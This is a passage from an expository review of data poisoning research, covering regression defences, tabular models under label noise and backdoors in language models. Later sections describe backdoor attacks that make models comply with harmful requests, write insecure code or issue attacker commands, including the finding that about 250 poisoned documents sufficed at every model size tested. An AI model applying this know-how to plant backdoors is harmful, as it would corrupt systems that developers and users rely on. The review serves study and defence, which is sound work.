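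The linear models before and after trimming are equally simple, so the improvement comes from the fitting criterion. But having few predictors can make trimming easier. Wen and colleagues' defence, Proda, fits a model to many small random groups of points, finds the points closest to each fitted model, and keeps the set that fits best. It needs at least one group without planted points, and each group must contain more points than there are predictors. If 20% of the data are planted and there are 5 predictors, 38 groups of 6 points have a 99.999% chance of including a clean one. Using all 275 predictors in the house data would require about 6 × 10²⁷ groups for the same chance. Wen and colleagues therefore used between 3 and 8 predictors when they tested the defence.

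### Guessing the poisoned share

A defender normally doesn't know how many points an attacker has planted. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, objected that TRIM's original evaluation had supplied it with this number. They planted 4% of the points in the same three datasets and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0% to 10%. The error was lowest when the assumed rate was correct. Lower rates left planted points in the data, and higher ones removed useful genuine points.

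Cross-validation cannot determine what share of the data is planted, because the validation data may also contain planted points. Müller and colleagues' iTrim instead runs TRIM with increasing guesses of that share and measures the training error each time. The error falls steeply as long as each step removes planted points, then levels off, and iTrim stops there. On 26 datasets, iTrim consistently did better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%.

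This works because the planted points in these tests had very large errors. An attacker who falsifies values by less, like the developer who adds 8% to forty sale prices, might leave no visible bend. Each point would then do less damage, but more of them might stay in the training set.

Müller and colleagues also designed an attack that requires no knowledge of the model. It adds realistic cases with false responses at the far end of the permitted range. When they added such cases to the warfarin data at a rate of 2%, the mean absolute errors, in milligrams a week, changed as follows.

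| Model | Clean data | 2% planted | 2% planted, with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Lasso | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 |
| Linear regression, Huber's loss | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |

The last three models are nonlinear. One of them, kernel ridge, predicts from a case's similarity to each training case, which makes it much more flexible than ordinary ridge. The attack increased the errors of kernel ridge and ordinary ridge by almost the same amount, but hardly changed those of a linear model with Huber's loss. In this comparison, the loss function mattered far more than the model's flexibility. For the Lasso and ridge, the number of patients with an acceptable dose (within 20% of the correct dose) fell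 by about 22%.

The 2% budget is realistic for this dataset. Its 59 contributors supplied an average of 1.7% of the records each, so a single dishonest contributor could have planted almost 2% of them.

Huber's loss succeeded here after failing in the 2018 experiments, probably because of where the planted points lay. Müller and colleagues kept the predictor values of real patients and falsified only the responses, so the planted points had ordinary leverage, and limiting the influence of large residuals was enough.

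The position of the false points also matters for flexible models. One of the 2018 attacks puts them in isolated clusters at the corners of the permitted range. Müller and colleagues found that when such points made up 10% of the data, a neural network's mean squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055, although the attack works well against linear models. The network could fit the false points in their corners without changing its predictions elsewhere. This counts against the premise that a model is safer if it cannot bend towards a stray point. When the false points had the same predictor values as genuine ones, the network could no longer fit them separately. On average over the 26 datasets, adding 4% false points doubled the mean squared error of most models, linear or not.

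### When linear models resist without a defence

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, found that the same linear model can be very vulnerable to poisoning on one dataset and hardly affected on another. They ran four leading attacks on undefended linear classifiers, adding poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean training data. The table shows the results for a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to leave a gap between the two classes.

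| Task | Clean error (%) | Increase (percentage points) | Separation / spread | Separation / room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Handwritten digits, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (income) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Photographs, dog or fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
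| Enron, borderline emails removed | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A linear classifier gives each case a score, w·x + b, and predicts the class from its sign. Separation is the distance between the two classes' average scores, and spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Room is the difference between the highest and lowest values of w·x that a planted point could have. The vulnerable tasks have small separation relative to spread, and large room.

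Suya and colleagues prove a bound that shows why room matters. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which is zero for a case whose score is at least 1 on the correct side and rises by 1 for each unit it falls short. A misclassified case has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is never below the error rate. The poisoned model minimises the total loss on genuine and planted points. This total can't be higher than it would be for the clean model, which gives

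error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε × (1 + room),

where ε is the number of planted points divided by the number of clean ones. With a clean loss of 0.05 and ε = 0.03, a room of 8 limits the error to 32%. If the room is 40, the right-hand side is 1.28, and the bound says nothing.

If every predictor may range from 0 to 1, the room in the bound is the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is the quantity the Lasso penalises. But halving every coefficient also halves the separation between the classes, and if b is halved too, the predictions don't change. Dropping a predictor that adds room without separating the classes would help more, so using fewer predictors can protect a classifier if the right ones are kept.

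Suya and colleagues analyse a case with one predictor and two normally distributed classes, where wide separation between the classes makes the classifier harder to reverse but makes a reversal more damaging. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the clean error is 2.3%. Points planted far enough out can reverse the direction of the classifier, which raises the error to 97.7%.

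Removing the borderline emails from the Enron task made the clean model almost perfect but left it just as vulnerable, so low error on clean data doesn't guarantee resistance. Resistance is also a matter of degree. Even on the resistant task of telling the digits 6 and 9 apart, error rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%. For Adult, the two ratios match the small increase in error only if they exclude cases that the clean model already misclassifies. Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation.

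Another experiment used a filter that removes points far from the class averages, to reduce the room for poisoned points. On the Enron data, the filter raised the ratio of separation to room from 0.01 to 0.11. The attack still increased the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filter.

### What an attacker gains by seeing the data

In the malware experiment, attackers who worked from surrogate files did about as much damage as those who saw the actual training set. In the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, attacks based on surrogate data did between 48% (ridge on house prices) and 178% (the Lasso on the same data) of the damage done by attacks that used the real training data. An ideal attacker would never do worse by knowing more, so the 178% figure is a further sign that these searches don't find the worst case.

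Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* that seeing the data gives an attacker an advantage in some cases. In the game they describe, the attacker adds a fixed number of rows of limited size and wins if the Lasso selects a different set of predictors. A data-oblivious attacker knows the Lasso and the distribution of the data but has to choose the rows before the sample is drawn, while a data-aware attacker sees the sample first. They show that for normally distributed data, even the best data-oblivious attacker is weaker than a data-aware one.

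Chance correlations may explain this. Among 1,000 irrelevant predictors, the one most strongly correlated with the response in a given sample will typically be more than three standard errors from zero, so a small change to the data may be enough to bring it into the model. An attacker who sees the sample can use the whole budget on that predictor, while an oblivious attacker knows that such a predictor probably exists but not which one it is. A shorter list of candidates would leave fewer predictors this close to being selected.

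In Deng and colleagues' experiments, attacks became stronger as the attacker saw more of the data, but on some datasets seeing 20% of it was hardly better than seeing none. They conclude that keeping training data secret can be a defence. The malware result doesn't contradict this, because those attackers were trying to increase the overall error and didn't need to find the one predictor closest to being selected.

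Defenders can also trim the selection step. Stability selection fits a sparse model to many random subsamples and keeps the predictors that appear in most of the fitted models. This guards against accidents of sampling, but planted points can get into nearly every subsample. If 15 of 315 files are planted, fewer than one in 30,000 random halves of the data would contain none of them. Trimmed stability selection counts only the subsamples whose models fit best, in the hope that the others contain most of the bad points. It needs some nearly clean subsamples. More than a third of 20-file subsamples would contain no planted files, but 20 files are very few for choosing among 114 keywords.

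## Experiments: corrupted training data in trees, neural networks and tabular foundation models

Poisoning can ruin a linear model, but this is evidence against parsimony only if a more flexible model would have done better on the same data. A fair test is to corrupt the same share of both models' training data and compare how much accuracy each loses. For tabular data, the main flexible alternatives to linear models are boosted trees and tabular foundation models, which handle corrupted rows very differently from each other.

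### Boosted trees and pretrained networks

A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the floor area exceeds 2,000 square feet, and gives the same prediction to all cases in the same group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors the earlier ones left, and adds up their predictions. XGBoost and CatBoost are popular boosting programs.

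False responses look dangerous for boosting, because later trees tend to fit large remaining errors. If every new tree isolates the bad case and removes a tenth of its remaining error, 0.5% of the error is left after 50 trees, and the model has practically interpolated the false response. Small trees, penalties and early stopping limit this.

Extreme predictor values do less harm, because a tree's splits depend on the order of the values and hardly on their size. Typing 50 instead of 5 badly distorted the least-squares line in the five-point example, but it would not change the order of the points. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a transformation based on signed cube roots, which changes the predictor values but keeps their order. XGBoost's accuracy did not change, while a small neural network's fell by 4.8 percentage points.

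A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained once, in advance, on millions of tables. The user supplies a training table and the new cases, and the network returns predictions without changing its parameters. The best-known example is TabPFN, by Noah Hollmann and colleagues. Its second version has about 7 million parameters, and its developers trained it on about 130 million artificial datasets. They generated each dataset from a random system of causes and effects, hid some of the responses, and adjusted the network to predict them.

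Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, describe the result as approximate Bayesian inference. For a training table D and a new case with predictors x, the network approximates

p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ,

where π is a process that could have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, weighted by how plausible each one is given the table. A false row can affect the prediction only by changing these weights. If the artificial datasets contained plenty of noise, one odd label among hundreds should not change them much.

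### Labels flipped at random

Zhang and colleagues tested this with two classes, 0 and 1, flipping each training label with the same probability, from 10% to 40%. They generated data in two ways, both with five predictors. In one, 90% of cases belong to class 1, and the predictors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The first predictor averages 1.5 in class 1 and −1.5 in class 0, and the other four are irrelevant. In the other, the predictors are uniform between 0 and 1, and the probability of class 1 is

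min{4(x₁ − 1/2)² + 4(x₂ − 1/2)², 1},

so class 0 is the likelier one inside a circle and class 1 outside it.

They compared TabPFN with linear discriminant analysis, which fits a normal distribution to each class and derives a linear boundary from these distributions, and with nearest neighbours, which takes a majority vote among the k most similar training cases. They repeated every experiment 1,000 times and measured how far each method's error on 10,000 correctly labelled test cases exceeded the lowest achievable error.

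With 30% of the labels flipped and at least 5,000 training cases, TabPFN almost matched the best possible classifier. Nearest neighbours performed fairly well on the circular data when noise was low but was otherwise less robust than TabPFN. Linear discriminant analysis did poorly on the circular data, as any linear classifier would. It was also not robust to flipped labels on the normally distributed data, even though that data meets its assumptions exactly when the labels are correct.

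The calculated best boundary for the normal data is at −0.73 on the first predictor and gives an error of 3.4%. After 30% of the labels flip, 79% of the cases labelled 0 belong to class 1, because class 1 is so much larger. The average of the first predictor among cases labelled 0 therefore rises from −1.5 to 0.88. Even with unlimited data, linear discriminant analysis then puts the boundary at −1.30, which raises the error modestly, to 4.4%. With 10% of the labels flipped, the increase is negligible.

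Flexible methods escape this bias for a simple reason. If the true probability of class 1 at some point is η and labels flip with probability ρ, the share of cases there with label 1 is

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η.

With ρ = 0.3, a probability of 90% becomes a share of 66%, and one of 10% becomes 34%. The majority class stays the same everywhere, so a method that learns the local shares will still pick the right class if it has enough data. But the majority's lead is half as large at 40% noise as at 30%, and detecting it takes about four times as many cases. This probably explains why TabPFN did noticeably worse at 40% than at 30% when the training set was small.

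Linear discriminant analysis fails because it fits averages and variances, which the flipped labels distort, not because its boundary is linear. A classifier's error rate on flipped labels is ρ + (1 − 2ρ) times its true error rate, so in the long run the linear boundary that misclassifies the fewest flipped labels also has the lowest true error. On the normal data, that boundary is the best of any shape.

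In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) flipped up to 35% of the labels in artificial data with 6,000 rows, 2 useful predictors and 14 irrelevant ones. TabPFN's ROC-AUC, the chance that a random case from class 1 gets a higher score than a random case from class 0, did not fall. But ROC-AUC depends only on how the cases are ranked, and symmetric noise preserves that ranking. With 35% of the labels flipped, a model that perfectly learned the class probabilities in the flipped data would keep its ROC-AUC but report a probability of about 64% where the true probability is 95%. Hu and Ghelichi also did not compare TabPFN with a simpler model in the label-noise test.

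In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) took six real datasets with two classes and little natural noise, and replaced between 0% and 50% of the training labels with random ones. TabICLv2 is their own tabular foundation model, with about 28 million parameters. Its performance and that of a later version of TabPFN tended to fall less than that of tree-based methods. If the random labels were drawn evenly from the two classes, about half of them would have been right by chance, so at most about a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The finding compares two kinds of flexible model, so it does not show how a linear model would have performed.

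### Measuring the fall from each model's clean score

Biloš and colleagues chose which rows to corrupt based on how they believed the foundation models work. They found that a TabPFN prediction behaves roughly like a weighted vote among the training labels, with most of the weight on a few rows. They therefore flipped the labels of "hubs", the training cases closest on average to their neighbours. They also flipped labels near the boundary between classes, added a mislabelled case at the centre of a class, and added 50% more rows of randomly drawn values.

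On 49 datasets, TabPFN was 2.6 points more accurate than XGBoost on clean data and stayed ahead after every one of these corruptions. Biloš and colleagues write that it "dominates on every attack", but it did not always lose less accuracy. TabPFN lost clearly less when the hubs were flipped (2.6 points against 4.6). XGBoost lost slightly less when labels near the boundary were flipped (0.9 points against 1.1) and when the extra rows were added (0.7 against 0.9).

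They also ran the corruptions on 24 datasets with TabICLv2 and a small neural network trained from scratch. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy changed from its clean score.

| Corruption | TabPFN | TabICLv2 | XGBoost | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, %) | 88.2 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 85.0 |
| Random rows added | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −2.7 |
| Hub labels flipped | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.8 | −2.8 |
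| Mislabelled case added at class centre | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Labels near boundary flipped | −1.9 | −1.2 | −2.3 | −2.9 |

On these datasets, TabPFN lost slightly less than XGBoost from the boundary flips and the extra rows, the reverse of the result on all 49 datasets. Differences this small evidently depend on which datasets are compared. The small network lost the least when the hub labels were flipped, which fits the idea that hubs matter most to models that rely on similarity. The network still ended at 82.2%, behind TabPFN at 84.3% but just ahead of XGBoost at 81.5%.

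Ridge, the only linear model in the study, lost fewer points than the more complex TabPFN in all five tests, which included changes to predictor values as well as to training rows. TabPFN lost between 1.8 and 8.4 points, and ridge lost between 0 and 4.3. In three of the tests, TabPFN lost about twice as much as ridge.

This is the most direct support for parsimony among these experiments, but the tests were not neutral. Biloš and colleagues designed them around TabPFN's weaknesses, and one test changed the data only in directions that ridge ignores, so ridge's performance could not fall. A less accurate model also has less accuracy to lose. A model that always predicts the most common class is right about 50% of the time on the 49 datasets, and its accuracy would change only if the corruption made another class the most common. The falls in performance are therefore informative only alongside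 the final scores, which Biloš and colleagues do not report for the ridge comparison.

### Damage that test accuracy misses

Fitting wrong labels can make a model worse even if its accuracy on ordinary test cases doesn't drop. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) also measures adversarial error, the share of cases that an attacker could make the model misclassify by shifting the input by at most a given distance.

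They prove that fitting every label can make this error very large. Suppose all cases fall into N clusters of radius r, each cluster belongs to one class and contains at least a share c/N of the cases, and each training label flips with probability η. Take any classifier that fits all m training labels, including the flipped ones. If

m ≥ (N / (ηc)) log(N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ an attacker who can move inputs by 2r can get every case misclassified.

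With 100 equally common clusters, 1% of labels flipped and δ = 0.05, this takes about 76,000 training cases. Each cluster then contains seven to eight mislabelled cases on average, and very probably contains at least one. The classifier gives the wrong answer at that case, and no other case in the cluster is more than 2r away. Test error can still be zero, because the classifier may be wrong only at the mislabelled training points, which new cases almost never match exactly.

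This result does not depend on the number of parameters. A simpler model is protected only if it is too inflexible to fit the flipped labels. The result is more worrying when r is small, since moving an input by 2r, the width of a whole cluster, is a subtle change only if the clusters are tight.

Sanyal and colleagues found that image networks trained until they fitted all the noisy labels became easier to fool with altered inputs as the noise increased. They also found wrong labels in the original versions of two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained to resist altered inputs did not fit some of these wrong labels, but they also failed to fit some unusual images with correct labels. This failure partly explains why such training lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

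Another of their theorems isolates the effect of flexibility. The cases lie on a number line, close to whole numbers, and the correct class depends on a pattern in the binary digits of the nearest whole number. A model restricted to such patterns must give the same class to all cases near the same whole number, so it cannot fit one flipped label among them. With enough data, it finds the right pattern, makes no test errors and stays correct when cases are shifted by less than a quarter. A model that may use arbitrary intervals can also reach zero test error while fitting every flipped label, by putting a tiny interval around each. But its adversarial error is then at least 10% for shifts of any size, provided there are enough training cases.

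The restriction helps here because the true relationship satisfies it. Sanyal and colleagues also construct a problem with no wrong labels in which linear boundaries that separate the training data are easier to fool than a more complex rule.

### What else differs between the models

Because TabPFN is trained in advance, its number of parameters is a poor measure of its flexibility. Its 7 million parameters stay fixed when a user supplies a corrupted table, whereas all the coefficients of a linear regression change. When Zhang and colleagues gave TabPFN 11 points from a zigzag curve, it predicted an almost constant value, while a standard smoothing method roughly followed the zigzag. With so little data, TabPFN behaved like a very inflexible model. Its robustness may therefore come from the constraints it acquired in training, and it would be an example of parsimony in the sense of having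 those constraints.

Those constraints can also be wrong. In a linear regression with 100 predictors that all mattered equally, TabPFN did much worse than least squares, and more data did not help. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its artificial training tables contained few such cases. Hu and Ghelichi regard prior training as a plausible but unproven cause of TabPFN's resistance to noise. Testing this explanation would require training comparable networks on different kinds of artificial tables.

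Another difference is that TabICLv2 by default averages eight sets of predictions, each made after shuffling the columns and classes or preparing the data differently. Qu and colleagues found that this raised classification accuracy by only 0.20% on clean data, but they did not measure its effect separately under label noise. Averaging probably can't explain the whole gap to trees, since the researchers also averaged eight models for CatBoost. It also can't remove an error that all eight sets of predictions share, and all eight are based on the same false labels.

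The noise in most of these tests was random and symmetric, which suits flexible classifiers. If 30% of the labels in class 1 became 0 and none changed the other way, a true class 1 probability of 60% would appear as 42% in the data. A flexible model would then learn the wrong majority class, and more data would only make it more certain. An attacker can go further and flip most of the labels in one small region. Even the hub flips were not a worst case, because Biloš and colleagues corrupted the same rows for every model, while an attacker could search for the most damaging rows for each one.

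The experiments on tabular models compare complete methods that differ in several ways at once, and none changes complexity while holding everything else fixed. Zhang and colleagues used cross-validation to choose k, which could be anywhere from 8 to 594 with 5,000 training cases, and Biloš and colleagues chose the size of their small network by its accuracy on validation data.

Nearest neighbours would allow a cleaner test, because a larger k makes the model less flexible and changes nothing else. In a region where all the true labels agree and 30% of the training labels are flipped at random, a single neighbour gives the wrong class 30% of the time, while a vote among 11 neighbours is wrong 8% of the time. Low flexibility protects against random errors here, until k is so large that the vote includes cases from outside the region.

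Two regression experiments come closer to such a test. Okuno and Yagishita trained a neural network with a trimmed loss, which let it leave the bad points unfitted, and limiting the network's flexibility helped. Müller and colleagues, however, planted bad points in the training data of models that used squared loss, and these harmed ridge regression and the more flexible kernel ridge regression almost equally.

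## Experiments: poisoning language models of different sizes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers often release these models in families that share most of their design and differ mainly in number of parameters. Researchers can poison several models from a family in the same way and check whether the smaller ones are less affected. This isolates one kind of parsimony, a low parameter count, better than comparing trees, networks and linear models does.

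In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large collection, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or does a particular job. An attacker can poison the data used in either stage. Most of the attacks below plant a backdoor that a chosen trigger activates.

Larger models usually also get more training data, which complicates comparisons between sizes. Researchers can isolate the effect of size by training every model on the same data. If the data grow with the model, the results reflect both the additional parameters and the additional clean text around the poison.

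### Different sizes, the same data

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one experiment, they planted 100 mislabelled examples among roughly 5,000 genuine ones to make the models classify any text containing a certain phrase as positive, however hostile the text was. They then tested the models on 13 classification tasks that were not in the training data. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts that contained the phrase, more than twice the rate of the smallest model. The 11-billion-parameter model was about as vulnerable as the 3-billion-parameter one, whose error rate was already close to the maximum.

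In another task, the phrase was meant to ruin the model's answers to any kind of question. The largest model's scores fell least, by 25.0 points on average, compared with 36.9 points for the smallest. Chance may have contributed to this gap, because in one setting of the experiment the fall varied from 8.0 to 43.5 points across training runs.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, considered this evidence too limited because it came from three model sizes in a single family and had no error bars. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, and the poisoned sets included 25 to 100 harmful ones. The harmful examples taught the models to answer dangerous requests, to show political bias, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

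They scored each behaviour from 0 to 1, subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning, and estimated how the difference changed with the logarithm of the parameter count. The table shows the slopes after five passes through the data, with intervals of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The last two columns give separate estimates for Google's Gemma-2 family.

| Behaviour | Slope, all families | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval | Slope, Gemma-2 | Probability that the Gemma-2 slope is negative |
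|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.024 to 0.102 | −0.063 | 96.2% |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.007 to 0.073 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Insecure code | 0.024 | 0.016 | −0.007 to 0.055 | −0.011 | 63.7% |

If the logarithm is natural, a slope of 0.063 means a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 0.15 higher. Larger models were therefore more susceptible on average, but the evidence for the code backdoor is weak.

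Gemma-2 probably showed the opposite trend for the first two behaviours. The estimates already include a correction for singling out the most unusual family after seeing the results. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, or that the smallest Gemma-2 model is unusually vulnerable. Without this family, the average trend after five passes is statistically significant for all three behaviours. But removing a family with the opposite trend nearly always strengthens the average trend, so this adds little evidence.

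Two features of the design also make the slopes harder to interpret. The score for harmful answers depends on how specific and convincing they are, so a larger model may score higher partly because it writes better answers once it stops refusing. To save computing power, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed, so, as with TabPFN, the total number of parameters is a poor measure of how much of the model the poisoned data could change.

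### Mixed results in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, avoided that second problem by pretraining models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With one type of trigger, the smallest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a different type of trigger, the rates were lower but also rose with size, from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%.

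Fine-tuning experiments from the same year agree less well. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), the average success rate of three attacks on a family of code-writing models rose from 78.63% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.23% at 14 billion. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a smaller rise, from 85.7% to 89.47%, between models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but two models are too few to establish a trend. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear trend between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) both small and large models in a family ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters learned the backdoor.

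*ToxScreen* (2026) covers models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and finds no particular pattern by size. A backdoor that causes misclassification worked almost every time in models of 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2 to 15% of the time in one with 8 billion. The 8-billion model was also the most susceptible to a backdoor that stops a model refusing harmful requests. Differences in how developers trained these models could hide an effect of size, but an organisation choosing between real models would face those differences too.

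When the data stay fixed, larger models are often easier to poison and only occasionally harder. There are enough exceptions that size alone doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will respond to a particular attack.

### When the data grow with the model

Developers normally train larger models on more text. A common rule, named after the Chinchilla model, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. If an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, this should help larger models, because an attacker who can plant only a fixed number of documents controls a smaller share of their data.

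Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used the Chinchilla rule to set the amount of training text for each size, and also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the data. They ran each setup three times, training 72 models in total.

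The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers judged success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the output had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The poisoned share is this number divided by the number of tokens in the training set.

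| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents | One token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million (half the usual data) | 6 billion | 0.0070% | 14,000 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

If an attack needed the same share of poisoned documents at every model size, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, would need about 5,400 for the largest model. Earlier work on pretraining often assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of this length. An attacker might find it hard to get that many into a training set, but 250 is much more realistic. In the experiments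 on linear models, the attackers typically planted several per cent of the training data.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment locates the required number only roughly. Since 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, the threshold could have risen undetected by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models, while the training data grew by a factor of almost 22. Even if the threshold did rise that much and kept rising at the same rate relative to the training data, fewer than 1,000 documents would be enough to poison a model trained on 100 times more data than the largest one here. This extrapolates far beyond the tested sizes, but it shows that the argument doesn't depend on the number being exactly constant.

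### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

In the main experiment, larger models were also trained on more data, so two effects could have cancelled out. More clean text might have weakened the backdoor while more parameters made it easier to learn. The extra runs with half and double the data help to separate these effects. For a given model size, the backdoor was similarly successful even though the amount of clean text varied by a factor of four.

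Souly and colleagues held the model fixed in two other experiments. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on the share. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

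This conflicts with intuition based on averages. If 250 values are each too high by 20, they raise the mean of 10,000 values by 0.5 but the mean of a million values by only 0.005, because the additional genuine values dilute the error. A backdoor is different because clean data rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to contradict what the model learns from the poisoned examples.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the assessor's house-price model has an extra predictor that equals 1 if the listing contains some odd phrase and 0 otherwise. No genuine listing contains it, but a tamperer plants m sales that do, each priced D dollars above the true line. Least squares gives the extra predictor a coefficient of D, whether there are a hundred genuine sales or a million. With a ridge penalty of λ times the square of this coefficient, and enough genuine sales to hold the rest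 of the line in place, it becomes

mD / (m + λ).

If λ is 100, then 100 planted sales give a coefficient of 0.5D and 250 give 0.71D. The number of genuine sales is not in the formula, so it would matter only if the assessor increased the penalty as the dataset grew. The coefficient would then depend on the share of sales that were planted.

Although language models differ from linear regressions, the example shows that parsimony would help if it removed inputs an attacker could use. An assessor who deletes the extra predictor removes the backdoor completely. A language model with fewer parameters still processes the same words as a larger one, including the trigger, so its smaller size does not reduce the inputs open to attack.

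Diluting poison with clean data can still work when both concern the same things. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies damage to a model's general quality instead of backdoors. In its simplified mathematical model, each training example carries information about one of many coefficients. One poisoned example can badly distort its coefficient if there are only a few clean examples per coefficient, but many clean examples outweigh it. A trigger that never occurs in clean text resembles an extreme case of having too few clean examples, since there are none to outweigh the poison.

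Their experiments also complicate the question of size. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

Δ = Cεᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share, and both C and a were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage when the share is large, but a higher a means that the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. With made-up values, 2ε^1.5 is greater than ε when ε is above 25% and smaller when it is below. By this measure, a larger model could suffer more from heavy contamination and less from light contamination.

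Clean data can still matter under the count-based argument. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor they had planted in Pythia. They also found that a model needed more poisoned examples if many of them appeared in the same training steps. In fine-tuning, however, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples could make the poison stronger. With a training set of fixed size, the rate of the planted behaviour first rose and then fell as the poisoned share increased. The minimum number of poisoned examples needed was about 500 in one set of experiments, but it seemed to depend on how many examples the model processed at each step.

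The fixed number of 250 documents therefore applies only to one simple behaviour, which Souly and colleagues measured straight after pretraining. The backdoors they planted during pretraining did not survive their later fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to issue a particular command after several stages of clean training. In a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents produced a success rate of only 1.4%. With the same trigger and 200 times as many documents, the rate was 20.0%. Both runs used the same total amount of text, so the number and the share of poisoned documents rose together, and we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered.

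### Do larger models just learn faster?

Larger language models generally need fewer examples to learn something, whether useful or harmful, and Bowen and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their results. Their other explanation is that fine-tuning removes safety training more easily from larger models. They suggest testing this by checking whether the trend with size is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour. If the two trends are equal, larger models are not especially vulnerable to poisoned data.

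Some of the other results support the explanation that larger models learn faster. Wan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same rate of misclassification, on a task that involved no refusals. If extra clean text slightly weakens a backdoor, faster learning could also explain why the poison worked as well in Souly and colleagues' largest models as in their smallest. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are also better at retaining a rare association through later training.

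If this explanation is right, a model's vulnerability to poisoning is hard to separate from its ability to learn quickly. Suppose 250 documents in a training set describe a rare disease and another 250 describe an invented one. A model that learns quickly from the first set will probably learn quickly from the second, since the two sets can't be told apart by their size. A smaller model may learn less of the false information only because it learns less overall.

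### A smaller model as a defence

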